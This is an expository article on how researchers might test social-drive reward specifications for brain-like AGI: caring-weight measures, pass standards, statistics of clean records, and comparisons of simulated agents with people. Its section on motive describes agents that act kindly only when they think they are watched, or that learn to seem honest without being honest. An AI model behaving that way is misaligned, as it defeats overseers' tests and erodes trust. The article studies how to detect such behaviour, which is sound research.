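# Success criteria for a tested social-instinct specification

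## What a social-instinct specification is and how it could be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI would learn and act by algorithms similar in principle to those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, studies how programmers could keep such a machine from being indifferent to people. One of his approaches starts from human social instincts, the innate drives that underlie compassion and norm-following but also spite and status-seeking. A social-instinct specification describes such drives exactly enough for a programmer to write them as code with adjustable settings.

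In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans cannot, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. He grants that some humans help while others make matters worse. A specification that borrows from human nature could produce either kind of agent, and we could not tell which by reading the code. This is the reason for testing candidate specifications on simulated agents before anyone installs one in a powerful system.

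### The learner and its reward function

Reinforcement learning trains software by using a piece of code, called the reward function, to score what an agent does as good or bad. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it does more of what scores well. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. "Model-based" means that the agent learns a model of the world and uses it to predict where an action would lead. The "actor" proposes what to do or think next, and the "critic" learns to estimate how much reward a proposal will bring, so that the agent can drop a bad idea before acting on it. A child who has burned a hand on a stove learns in roughly this way. The pain is the reward signal, and afterwards the thought of touching the stove is unpleasant enough to stop the child. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*,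 Byrnes cautions that the real algorithm would differ from any known one and would share with this family mainly the features that matter for safety.

Programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its reward function, and could put anything they liked into it, while the system would learn its own beliefs, skills and plans. Byrnes considers the reward function by far the most important way to influence what the AGI comes to want. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind that also learns a model and plans with it. If its programmers always set the reward to zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and never start to pursue a goal such as justice.

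Byrnes holds that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text. He says this arguably helps them follow common-sense instructions, but that the benefit will not carry over to brain-like AGI. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will need brain-like AGI. A researcher who reviewed Byrnes's theory for the magazine Asterisk pointed out that it is of little use for AI safety if larger language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, as many in the field believe.

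### Two subsystems in the brain

Part 3 of Byrnes's introductory series, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem is more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It begins life much like an untrained neural network and acquires its concepts and plans from experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution fixed most of its wiring, and it supplies dozens of rewards, including negative reward for pain and positive reward for eating when hungry. In a brain-like AGI, a trained model would take the place of the Learning Subsystem, and programmers would design the Steering Subsystem, as evolution did in the brain.

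This division makes social drives hard to explain. If an acquaintance says something about politics that implies you are stupid, the hurt comes from the Steering Subsystem, on Byrnes's account. But "acquaintance", "politics" and the grammar of the insult are concepts your cortex learned during your lifetime, so the genes cannot specify which neurons hold them. Part 13 of the series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, proposes a partial solution. Watching someone take a punch in the stomach activates some of the same learned patterns as taking one yourself, which sends a faint "cringe" signal to the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is fast and involuntary, and it need not lead to kindness, since an innate circuit can respond to another person's pain with concern or satisfaction, and to their happiness with envy. Programmers would face the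 same problem, because their code would have to detect that a person is suffering when nobody has labelled that concept inside the trained model.

The *Asterisk* reviewer cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex to learn. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and pushes the animal to seek company. The reviewer still thinks the theory's details are far from validated. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject his premise that the cortex learns from scratch. He also concedes that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet found the neurons that would mark another person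 as friend or enemy.

### The four drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes set out to explain how innate drives lie behind compassion, friendship and spite. He later split the output of one hypothetical brain circuit into four reward streams, according to whether your brain is treating another person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

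*Social drives 1* (2025) deals mainly with Sympathy Reward, which is positive when you think that someone you like feels good and negative when you think they feel bad. For example, you are happy for a friend who rings to say she got the job, even if she is on another continent, because believing that she is happy is enough. *Social drives 2* (2025) covers Approval Reward, the reward from thinking that someone you like feels good about you. It makes a compliment pleasant, even one you only recognise an hour later. Byrnes also gives the example of someone whose friends admire baggy jeans and who feels a little pride when putting on a pair, from imagining the friends' reaction. He traces credit-seeking, blame-avoidance and norm-following to Approval Reward, and suspects that many people turn their attention to how others see them thousands of times a day.

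The sign of the reward reverses when the other person is an enemy. Schadenfreude Reward is reward from thinking that an enemy feels bad, as when people enjoy watching a disliked colleague's presentation fall apart. Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights, commonly by needling a rival until he loses his temper.

Byrnes describes all this in words, but a rough formula makes plainer what a specification would contain:

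r = s × a × f

f is how the other person seems to feel, positive for pleasure and negative for distress. a is how strongly that person arouses one's attention, which tracks how important they seem, and s is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. So r is negative when a friend is in distress and positive when an enemy is. When the other person's feeling is about oneself, the same product gives Approval or Provocation Reward. The formula is a simplification, because Byrnes thinks that crossing from friend to enemy sets off different kinds of behaviour as well as changing the sign.

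Programmers could remove both hostile drives by always keeping s positive. Byrnes leans towards doing so, since an AGI could stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he thinks an agent with no spite might simulate spiteful people badly, so the designers might have to leave in a trace of spite, perhaps only during training.

Even a drive that sounds benign does not determine how a person behaves. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, and a person can end the unpleasantness by helping, by looking away, or by coming to see the friend as unimportant, as an enemy, or as doing fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these.

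### Two routes to safety, and why upbringing is not enough

Byrnes sees two routes to a safe brain-like AGI. On the "controlled AGI" route, designers choose a goal for the machine, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and then use the reward function, inspection of the trained model or other tools to make it pursue that goal. On the "social-instinct AGI" route, they install an edited version of the drives that sometimes make humans kind and let the machine's goals develop from them. Their confidence then rests on understanding the process that produced the goals. Humans show that such a process can work at least some of the time, but there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. Designers could combine the routes, and Byrnes has advised researchers to pursue both, though by 2026 he was much more pessimistic about controlled AGI.

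A human upbringing depends on innate drives that wolves lack. People who first hear of this problem often suggest raising the AGI in a loving human family. Byrnes replies that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees this way from birth, with affection and firm boundaries, and that the stories often end in serious injury.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made a more general version of this objection. A child's tendency to grow kind under kind treatment is itself a mechanism produced by natural selection. An AI that maximises the number of paperclips would keep doing so however kindly it was raised. Programmers could in principle write the conditional response, "become kind if your parents are kind", but Yudkowsky argued that unconditional kindness would be easier to write, so anyone who cannot write that will not manage the conditional version. Jilk and colleagues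 proposed in 2017 to raise a brain-like AGI in a loving family, but even they wanted to reverse-engineer human social instincts and install them first.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that feeling others' emotions as if they were one's own is a natural consequence of how brains learn to predict reward, and that evolution did not have to add it for its social benefits. Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that another person's pain and one's own are less alike than the argument requires, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. He also maintains that a desire lasts only while it matches a persistent pattern in the reward function. Empathy that arose because the brain mistook another person's feelings for its own would therefore fade with experience unless some innate drive kept rewarding it.

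Upbringing still matters. People from different cultures arrive at different ideas of a good life, and an AGI might take irreversible steps, or alter its own code, while it still had its early habits. Byrnes thinks good results need both suitable drives and suitable experience. He stresses that a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, so the uncontrolled real world would become part of its training.

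### What a test would involve

Nobody has tested a social-instinct specification in a brain-like AGI, because no such AGI exists. Byrnes says a fleshed-out plan, with test protocols for each of its assumptions, is still very far off. But his account of the drives implies the outline of a test, which would begin with code.

The code must give the reward function access to the agent's concepts of other people's feelings, make the agent pay attention to people, and turn the resulting thoughts into reward. To provide that access, Byrnes leans towards letting the agent watch a great deal of video of humans and then searching its trained model for the concepts of emotion, so that programmers can label them. Detectors for faces and speech would help to set the moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings the agent counts. A circle that is too narrow makes the agent callous towards some people,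 while one that is too wide makes it spend effort on the welfare of teddy bears. In a simulation, programmers know the true state of every simulated agent and could pass it straight to the reward function, but that would leave the recognition of feelings untested.

Next the researchers would train agents in a simulated society, starting from random settings because an agent that had already learned from human text might behave well only through imitation. The society needs many agents who can share, cheat, praise and shun, because Approval Reward does nothing without others whose opinions matter to the agent. This would take several runs, since the same drives can yield different adults. Byrnes believes that much of the variation in human personality comes from drives of different strengths, so the researchers would vary both the strengths and the childhoods. They could also raise a comparison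 group with no social drives and see whether concern for others appears in it and lasts, which would bear on the disagreement with Millidge.

Then they would measure what the agents do. An agent might have to give up food to spare another agent pain, or admit to damage that others have not noticed. Some of these situations must distinguish real virtue from apparent virtue. Byrnes expects an agent that learns from approval to pick up "coming across as honest" more easily than honesty, and both lead to the same behavior as long as someone is watching.

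Finally, the researchers compare the agents with a standard. If the agents fall short, the researchers change a setting or drop a drive and train a new population. Byrnes assumes that brain-like AGI would need far less computing power than most people imagine, which would make each round quick. Agents that pass could still face distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which they were trained or tested and those they later meet. Byrnes hopes that trials in a closed environment would provide some evidence of safety, but doubts that they would be enough on their own.

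The outline leaves open which standard a specification should meet. The three main candidates are matching, exceeding and robustness. Under the matching standard, a specification passes if its agents reproduce the human distribution of social behaviour, flaws included. Under the exceeding standard, it passes if its agents are reliably more prosocial than typical humans, meaning more willing to sacrifice their own interests to help others. Under the robustness standard, it passes if its agents stay caring at every tested level of power and capability.

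## How a pass mark is defined and measured

To turn any of these standards into a test, researchers have to settle five things before they look at results. The measure is the number they record for each agent. The reference is what they compare it with, which may be a sample of people or a fixed value. The threshold is how far from the reference the agents may fall, and the range of conditions is the set of situations in which the result has to hold. The tolerated error covers both the share of agents that may fail and the chance that a bad specification passes by luck. People who run drug trials make the same decisions when they measure blood pressure, compare it with a placebo group's, look for a drop of at least five points in adults under 70, and accept a 5% chance that an ineffective drug passes.

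The three standards can share a measure. Matching and exceeding both need data on people for comparison. Robustness needs a much wider range of conditions and a floor, which is the lowest caring weight the standard allows in any agent.

### The caring weight

An agent's caring weight, w, is how much it counts another's loss relative to its own. Researchers estimate it from choices. An agent pays a cost c to spare another a loss L when

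w ≥ c / L

An agent that gives another's loss a weight of w = 0.4 relative to its own will give up as much as 4 units of food to save the other from losing 10, but will refuse to give up 5. An agent with w = 1 counts the other's loss as fully as its own, and one with w = 0 is indifferent to it. An agent with a negative weight would give up food to harm the other.

Psychologists have measured the same quantity in people for years as the "welfare tradeoff ratio". Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, treat a person's utility as her own welfare plus the ratio times the other person's. Someone who takes $5 for herself over $10 for an acquaintance has a ratio below 0.5 towards him. *Imagining the Future Aged Self Reduces Ageism* used losses instead of gains, which is closer to the definition above. Participants chose between losing ¥3 to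 ¥15 themselves and letting another person lose ¥10, so the choices tested ratios from 0.3 to 1.5. *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies* varied the sum that participants could keep and calculated the ratio from the point at which they switched to benefiting the other person.

A single choice reveals little about the weight someone puts on another person's welfare. Someone who won't lend you her coat may value her own warmth slightly more than yours, or may want you to be cold. Qi and colleagues calculate that if weights lie between −2 and 3, it takes nine choices to locate someone's weight to within 0.5 and 49 to locate it to within 0.1. They propose a slider instead. Moving it to position x changes the participant's own payoff by −x² and the other person's by 2x, up to a scale factor. A participant with weight w maximises −x² + 2wx, which peaks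 at x = w, so the position she chooses equals her weight.

The slider is noisy. When 30 people answered twice about each of ten acquaintances, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.86. Given how widely the answers varied, this implies a typical error of roughly 0.4 in a single answer, which is too large to tell whether someone is above a floor of 0.1. Averaging about 70 answers would reduce the error to 0.05. People would get bored answering that many times, but programmers could reload a simulated agent from the same saved state and ask it as often as they liked.

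A tester also has to specify whose loss is at stake, because weights vary widely with the relationship. In that experiment, the average weight ranged from 0.86 towards the closest person on a participant's list to −0.86 towards the most distant. An agent devoted to its friends and cruel to strangers could therefore have an acceptable average. An agent's moral circle can be defined as the set of beings towards whom its weight is above zero.

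Some of what the measure picks up is a preference for even splits rather than concern. Many of Qi and colleagues' participants stopped the slider at 0.667, where both parties received the same amount, so a person who simply likes an even split looks like a person who cares a good deal. Researchers can separate the two by changing the payoffs so that the even split falls at a different slider position.

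### Three formulas

Let F_H(x) be the share of people whose caring weight is x or less, and F_S(x) the same share among the simulated agents. Under the matching standard, a specification passes if

D(F_S, F_H) < δ

D is a distance between the two distributions and δ is the tolerance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves at any value of x. If 30% of the agents but only 10% of people have a weight of 0.2 or less, the KS distance is at least 0.2. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, which equals the smallest average shift in the agents' weights that would reproduce the human distribution.

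The KS and Wasserstein distances can give different pictures of rare, extreme agents. Suppose a simulated population matches people perfectly except that 2% of its agents have a weight of −5 where the corresponding people have 0. The KS distance is only 0.02, because it doesn't depend on how far out the 2% lie, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. A tester who worries about a few vicious agents should prefer Wasserstein, and may also want to check the lower tail separately.

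A specification should not pass just because an ordinary significance test finds no difference between agents and people. Such a test rejects the assumption of no difference only on strong evidence, so the easiest way to pass would be to collect very little data. With ten agents and ten people, a KS test at the usual 5% level detects a difference only if the gap between the samples is 0.7 or more. Smaller gaps take a lot of data to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, estimates that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials for each system. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), it takes about nine runs of an AI agent to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and 36 to detect one point.

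An equivalence test starts by assuming that the distance is δ or more, and the specification passes only if the data make that implausible. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval for the distance and check that the whole interval lies below δ. If they test few agents, the interval is wide and the specification fails, which gives the developer a reason to test more. The tolerance δ cannot be arbitrarily small, because even two samples of people from the same town would differ a little by chance.

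Under the exceeding standard, a specification passes if

mean(w_S) > mean(w_H) + m

Here w_S and w_H are the weights of agents and people, and m is a margin, which may be zero. Because the developer is now claiming a difference, an ordinary one-sided test correctly puts the burden of proof on them. But very generous agents can offset callous ones in an average. A stricter version replaces the mean with a low quantile, such as the weight that only 5% of the population fall below, and requires the agents' figure to be higher than the human one.

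For the robustness standard, let w(k) be one agent's caring weight in condition k, and w₀ the floor. The agent meets the standard if

min over all k of w(k) > w₀

The formula takes the lowest weight across all tested conditions, so kind behavior in easy conditions cannot make up for callousness in a hard one. The tested conditions include those in which the agent holds power, for instance because its victim could never find out who did the harm. No finite test could show that every agent a specification might produce passes, so the tester must also state a tolerated share of failures and a level of confidence, such as "fewer than 1% of agents, with 95% confidence".

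### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people's caring weights follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the floor is 0.1. Agents match people if the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most 0.05, and exceed people if their mean is higher. They pass the robustness test if no more than 1% of them fall below the floor. Testers compare agents with people in ordinary conditions but check the floor in every condition.

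| Specification | Ordinary conditions: mean (spread) | Agents hold power: mean (spread) | Below the floor in the worst condition | Standard passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.2) | 6.7% | Matching |
| B | 0.6 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.2) | 31% | Exceeding |
| C | 0.4 (0.05) | 0.4 (0.05) | about one in a billion | Robustness |

Specification A copies the human distribution exactly. The floor is 1.5 standard deviations below its mean, so on a bell curve 6.7% of its agents fall short. Specification B produces agents that are kinder than people until they hold power. Then their mean drops to 0.2, only half a standard deviation above the floor, and 31% of them fall short. Specification C produces agents of ordinary kindness who hardly differ from one another or from one condition to the next. It lacks the unusually kind and unusually cruel agents found among people, so its Wasserstein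 distance from the human distribution is about 0.12 and it fails the matching standard.

These verdicts depend on the measure, the tolerance and the test conditions. If testers used the fifth percentile to judge whether agents exceed people, C would pass that standard too, since its fifth percentile is 0.32, compared with 0.07 for people. If they set the matching tolerance at 0.15, C would count as a human match. If they never put the agents in power, B would look safe as well as kind, because only 0.6% of its agents fall below the floor in ordinary conditions.

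The one-in-a-billion figure for C offers little reassurance because it depends on the bell curve holding six standard deviations from the mean, where nobody has any data. If one childhood in a thousand went badly wrong, the figure would be false, but the mean and spread would not visibly change.

### How much a clean record proves

What testers can do is count failures. Suppose that each agent fails with probability p and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

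p ≈ 3 / n

with 95% confidence. The approximation is good once n reaches a few dozen. *Physical AI* gives the exact bounds as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule when a side effect never turns up during trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that its absence does not show that the drug is free of it. To claim a failure rate below 1%, testers need about 300 clean trials. To claim one in a thousand they need about 3,000, and to confirm the invented figure for specification C they would need three billion.

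Small tests let bad specifications through. If testers raised 20 agents from specification A, there would be a 25% chance that none of them fell below the floor. Development increases this risk because researchers try again whenever a specification fails. If they tried five specifications, each as bad as A, the chance that at least one would pass a 20-agent test with no agent below the floor is about 76%. So the final test needs fresh agents and new situations, and the developers should not change the specification once they have seen the results.

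Adding conditions does not create the same problem. A bad specification meets the robustness standard only if it passes under every condition, including its worst one. If testers hold each condition to 95% confidence, the chance of that is at most 5%, however many easier conditions they add. Each added condition does require a few hundred more trials.

Copies of one trained agent are not independent, because they share whatever went right or wrong in training. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each test situation its own success probability, which all runs of an agent in that situation share. A thousand runs in one situation measure that probability very precisely but give no information about other situations. Agents that grew up in the same simulated society are not independent either, because they influenced one another, and if that society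 went wrong, all of them may have too. *Physical AI* warns of a similar problem with robots, whose trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator.

A standard rough correction for correlated trials counts n trials in groups of m as about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between trials in the same group. Suppose testers train ten agents and run 100 copies of each, and r is 0.5. Their 1,000 trials then count as about 20 independent ones. If they see no failures, they can claim a failure rate below 14%. Wrongly applying the 3/n rule to all 1,000 trials would have given 0.3%.

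A developer who plans to install one particular trained agent, and tests that agent itself, should count its runs in independently chosen situations. Variation between agents with different upbringings does not matter in this case. But this works only as long as the agent stays the same. Copies of a brain-like AGI that kept learning after release would have different experiences and drift apart, so a clean record from the original test would not cover them.

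Testers must also say what counts as one trial. An agent that behaves callously in one decision out of a thousand has an excellent record per decision, but if it makes a thousand independent decisions a day, it has a 63% chance of at least one callous act each day. The daily risk matters more for an agent that could do something irreversible.

Finally, the bound covers only situations like those in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task, warns against reading such bounds as unconditional safety claims. The bounds depend on assumptions about how the test is modelled and how well it carries over to real use, which audits do not check.

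### Why behavior does not settle motive

Two agents can have the same measured caring weight, w, for different reasons. An agent that counts others' losses at 0.4 of its own will give up as much as 4 units of food to spare another agent a loss of 10. An agent that cares about nobody will do the same if it expects a fine of 8 units for allowing that loss and thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, because its expected fine is 4 units. If the fine always grows in proportion to the loss, the two agents will make the same choice in every test where the chance of being caught is 50%, and testers will record w = 0.4 for both. When there is no chance of being caught, the caring agent will still give up as much as 4 units, while the other will give up nothing.

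Qi and colleagues describe their ratio as the sum of everything that moves a person to help, including reputation and social norms as well as direct concern, so the ratio alone can't show how much direct concern contributes. Social simulation has a more general version of this problem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, point out that a simulation that reproduces a social pattern provides only one sufficient explanation of it, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

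The natural remedy is to vary the chance of being caught and see whether the measured weight changes with it. This exposes an agent that behaves well only from fear of being caught, as long as the agent believes the chance has changed. If it suspects that someone is always watching, its estimate of the chance stays at 50% and it keeps behaving well. Designers of current simulations already take some care to prevent such suspicion. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which simulates a social network of language-model agents, the agents are never told that they are in an experiment, though a capable agent might work that out.

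Approval Reward is harder than fear to distinguish from sympathy. An agent driven by Approval Reward only needs to imagine its friends' reaction, so it would pass a test with no observers. But its kindness would depend on what those friends admire, and it might become less kind if it joined a group that admired ruthlessness.

Unlike psychologists, testers of a social-instinct specification can change the drives they are studying, because they wrote them. They can set Approval Reward to zero, raise a new population, and measure the caring weight again in situations with no observers. If the weight hardly changes, the helping does not depend on approval. They can also try to read the agent's critic and check whether thoughts of being caught lower its estimate for a callous plan. Neither method is decisive, because the new population has different agents with different histories, and the critic's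 estimates are useful only if the testers can identify the thought each one applies to.

### Checking simulated agents against people

No one has compared agents raised on a social-instinct specification with people. A large and quickly growing literature compares people with agents built on large language models. These agents learned from human text, so they are poor evidence about what innate drives would produce, but anyone testing a specification would face many of the same methodological problems.

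The weakest method is to ask whether the agents seem human. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact, and found that 15 relied solely on subjective checks, such as the researchers' own impressions, hired raters, or another language model's opinion. Most of the 35 relied on a single run. They prefer operational validity, a criterion from the older simulation literature that requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose across its intended domain of use. Many social media simulations fail this criterion because their designers check whether the posts read like human posts, when the purpose is to learn how users react to one another. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) similarly criticizes plausibility ratings and scores its agents against what real users did.

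For a social-instinct specification, operational validity means measuring choices in which an agent must give something up for others. What an agent says it would do is a poor substitute. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of measure in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. They asked agents built on five language models, and 54 people, to rate their willingness to do things such as volunteering, donating and recycling. Both groups also completed 60 trials in which a participant watched one player split $30 unfairly with another and could give up money to wipe out the unfair player's earnings.

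Qwen-2.5's average rating was close to the human average, but it rarely punished anyone in the punishment task. People punished less as the split became fairer and as punishing became more expensive, while DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair splits at a high rate almost regardless of the cost. A tester who looked only at average ratings would have missed both differences. A sample of 54 people is also too small to estimate precisely the tails of a human distribution, where a floor would lie.

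Even agreement on many findings can be misleading. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews one effort in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published studies. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Several other studies in the review found that language models' answers vary less than people's do. Specification C has this problem, which comparing only averages will not reveal. Some researchers therefore compare whole distributions, using measures such as the Wasserstein distance.

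In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) object to raw distances because they ignore chance variation in the human data. They also object to significance cut-offs, because studies with p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 get opposite labels on almost identical evidence. They rebuilt 12 classic experiments and ran agents from ten language models through them, using as many agents as there were human participants. One of their scores is the probability that the human and agent data support the same conclusion, and the other compares effect sizes. A plain correlation could be perfect even if every agent effect were ten times too large, so they chose a statistic that also penalises errors of scale.

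The best agent scored 0.265 out of 1 on effect size. Liu and colleagues calculated that an ideal replication with new human participants would score about 0.928, because the original studies have sampling error. Testers of a specification could set their matching tolerance in the same way, by first measuring how well one sample of people matches another. A different agent was best at reaching the same conclusions as people, scoring 0.53 out of 1. Agents did worst on strategic interaction, the group of studies that includes sharing money and trusting others with it. Most participants in the original experiments were from Western, educated and relatively rich societies, so the benchmark represents only some of the world's people.

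There is also disagreement about what the agents should match. A person's recorded choice in a situation is one of the things she might have done. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated agents should reproduce the whole range of plausible actions for that sort of person in that situation. For the caring weight, this means that testers should record how much each agent's choices vary as well as how much agents differ from one another. If every agent is callous one day in ten, the overall share of callous acts is the same as if a tenth of the agents are always callous. But in the second case, testers could in principle find the callous agents and remove them.

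None of this guarantees a good match in new situations. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers could safely treat language-model answers as human ones under two conditions. The scenarios must not have appeared in the model's training data, and the model's errors must not change the averages the analysis depends on. Agents raised from random settings, with no human text, would easily meet the first condition. The second is much harder to meet. In one simulation they cite, predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis that used them was off by about 30% because the errors were related to what was being studied. A specification could likewise match people closely on average while most of its errors fell in situations where agents hold power.

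Testers can partly protect themselves by defining the whole set of situations in advance, for example every combination of cost, loss, relationship and chance of being caught. They then tune the specification on a random sample of these situations and keep others for the final score. Hullman and colleagues describe this as a sound way to estimate accuracy over the defined set. They also favour collecting a smaller human sample alongside the simulated one and using it to correct the simulated results. Both methods require people who have faced the same situations as the agents, and nobody can recruit participants with the kind of power a brain-like AGI might have.

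## Matching the human distribution, flaws included

Under the matching standard, designers do not have to decide what a good agent would be like, because real people supply the target. Byrnes provides most of the arguments for this standard but does not hold it himself. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he warns against "slavishly copying" human social instincts into AGIs, partly because he would rather leave out bloodlust and teenage angst.

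### The existence argument

Byrnes argues that human-like AGIs can probably bring about a good future if humans can, and that if humans can't, nothing designers build will help. Designers therefore lose nothing by assuming that humans can.

Even if a machine with better values could succeed where humans alone would fail, humans would have brought about the good future by building it. But this weakens the argument for matching the human distribution. If humans could reach a good future only by building something better than themselves, human-like AGIs might have to do the same, and we would have little reason to leave them in charge in the meantime.

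The argument also concerns what is possible, while a safety test has to assess what is likely. Agents raised on a specification that meets the matching standard vary as much as people do, so raising one is like picking a person at random. Byrnes accepts that this is a problem and wants a detailed theory of how adults come to have different motives, so that designers can aim for agents like the people who help.

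Finally, humans did whatever good they have done as members of a large population. They could argue with one another, punish cheats and replace bad leaders, and even the worst tyrants eventually died. A single AGI with a human temperament might have no equals to restrain it. The existence argument is therefore stronger for a society of human-like agents than for one very powerful agent.

### Staying within the human range

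Byrnes describes an easy way and a hard way to argue that a social-instinct AGI is safe. The easy argument is that the AGI lies inside the human distribution in every respect, so whatever we observe in humans will also hold for it. The hard argument would require researchers to work out exactly how innate drives combine with life experience to form moral intuitions, and then choose the drives and experiences that produce the character they want. Byrnes calls the hard argument fraught and notes that nobody has yet written the textbook it would need.

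The easy argument would save a great deal of work, because what we know about which childhoods tend to go wrong, how people respond to flattery or isolation, and how embezzlers justify themselves would all be evidence about the AGI. Byrnes thinks even a partial resemblance helps, because designers who follow a human template can draw on human experience to look for ways the design could fail. He has also found the idea easy to explain. Some people who want faster AI development like the sound of an AGI with human-like social instincts, which matters because a safety plan is useless if developers won't adopt it.

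But every agent in a population can fall within the human range without the population reproducing that range. A million AGIs with the temperament of one decent, well-understood person would satisfy the easy argument but fail the matching standard because, like the agents in specification C of the worked example, they would be too alike. Byrnes's favourite design is of this kind. He would like an AGI with an unusually strong drive to find out the truth and share it, even with people who would rather not hear it. He places this temperament roughly within the human range but well towards the nerdy end. The easy argument is a reason to keep every agent within human limits, but not a reason to include cruel agents.

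### Flaws as a test of the theory

The best reason to include the flaws is that designers are unlikely to reproduce them by accident. Agents can share food for many reasons, so sharing alone is weak evidence that the designers understand human instincts. If the agents also gloat when an enemy is embarrassed, compete for status and shun people their friends dislike, and do so about as often as people do, luck becomes a much less plausible explanation. Similarly, a flight simulator that could not reproduce a stall would be of little use for training pilots, even though pilots try to avoid stalls.

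Byrnes's theory makes predictions that such a test could check. If the circuit behind Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward varies in strength between people, we would expect those who feel strongly for their friends also to care strongly about what those friends think. Byrnes has said that he may next try to reconcile his theory with the large literature on differences in human personality, which would be a first version of the matching test, done on paper.

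Studying people can also reveal useful mechanisms that a designer would otherwise miss. Byrnes thinks his own scrupulous honesty grew from an innate dislike of being confused. People who dislike confusion enjoy understanding things and come to admire others who share what they have worked out. Through Approval Reward, they then take pride in sharing what they understand too. A designer who picked drives for their moral appeal would be unlikely to choose an aversion to confusion, because it has nothing to do with kindness on its own. Byrnes doubts that anyone would have thought of such an indirect mechanism without the human example.

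The system people eventually use need not have human flaws. Researchers could raise a population with all the human drives, confirm that it behaves like people, and then take out spite or strengthen sympathy before building anything powerful. The match would give them grounds to trust the theory, and they could use it to predict what the change would do. They would still have to test the edited version, because it would differ from people in the drives they had changed.

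Testing this way might also do harm. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious even if designers try to prevent it. If he is right, a population raised to be as cruel as people are would contain real victims, and testers would need to raise many such populations.

### What people do in economic games

The most heavily studied measure of human generosity is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred such experiments. The average gift was 28.35% of the money, according to *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*. Engel also reconstructed 20,813 individual decisions, and in about 64% of them the dictator gave something. *Aging and wisdom* reports an average gift of 42.64% among those who gave.

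Agents could match the human average while behaving unlike people. If every agent gave 28%, the mean would be right, but 36% of people give nothing and none of the agents would. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions would be at least 0.36.

These figures do not translate directly into caring weights. Each euro a dictator gives up provides the recipient with exactly one euro, so by the formula in the previous section only someone with a weight of 1 or more should give anything. But most people give something, perhaps because they like even splits or want to think of themselves as generous. Testers would have to have the agents play the same game and compare their gifts with those people give.

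The human distribution also depends on how the experimenter describes the choice. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pools 39 experiments and 7,262 decisions. When dictators started with the money and could give some away, recipients ended up with about 27.5% of it. When recipients started with the money and dictators could take some, recipients kept about 35.5%. The two distributions are at least 0.08 apart in Wasserstein distance, because that distance is never smaller than the gap between the averages. A population that gave like people but ignored the framing would be off by at least that much in the taking version.

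Some experiments let dictators take money as well as give it, and Engel found that this option made no significant difference. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, records that Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed the data in 2014 and did find a significant effect, though they found the study otherwise robust.

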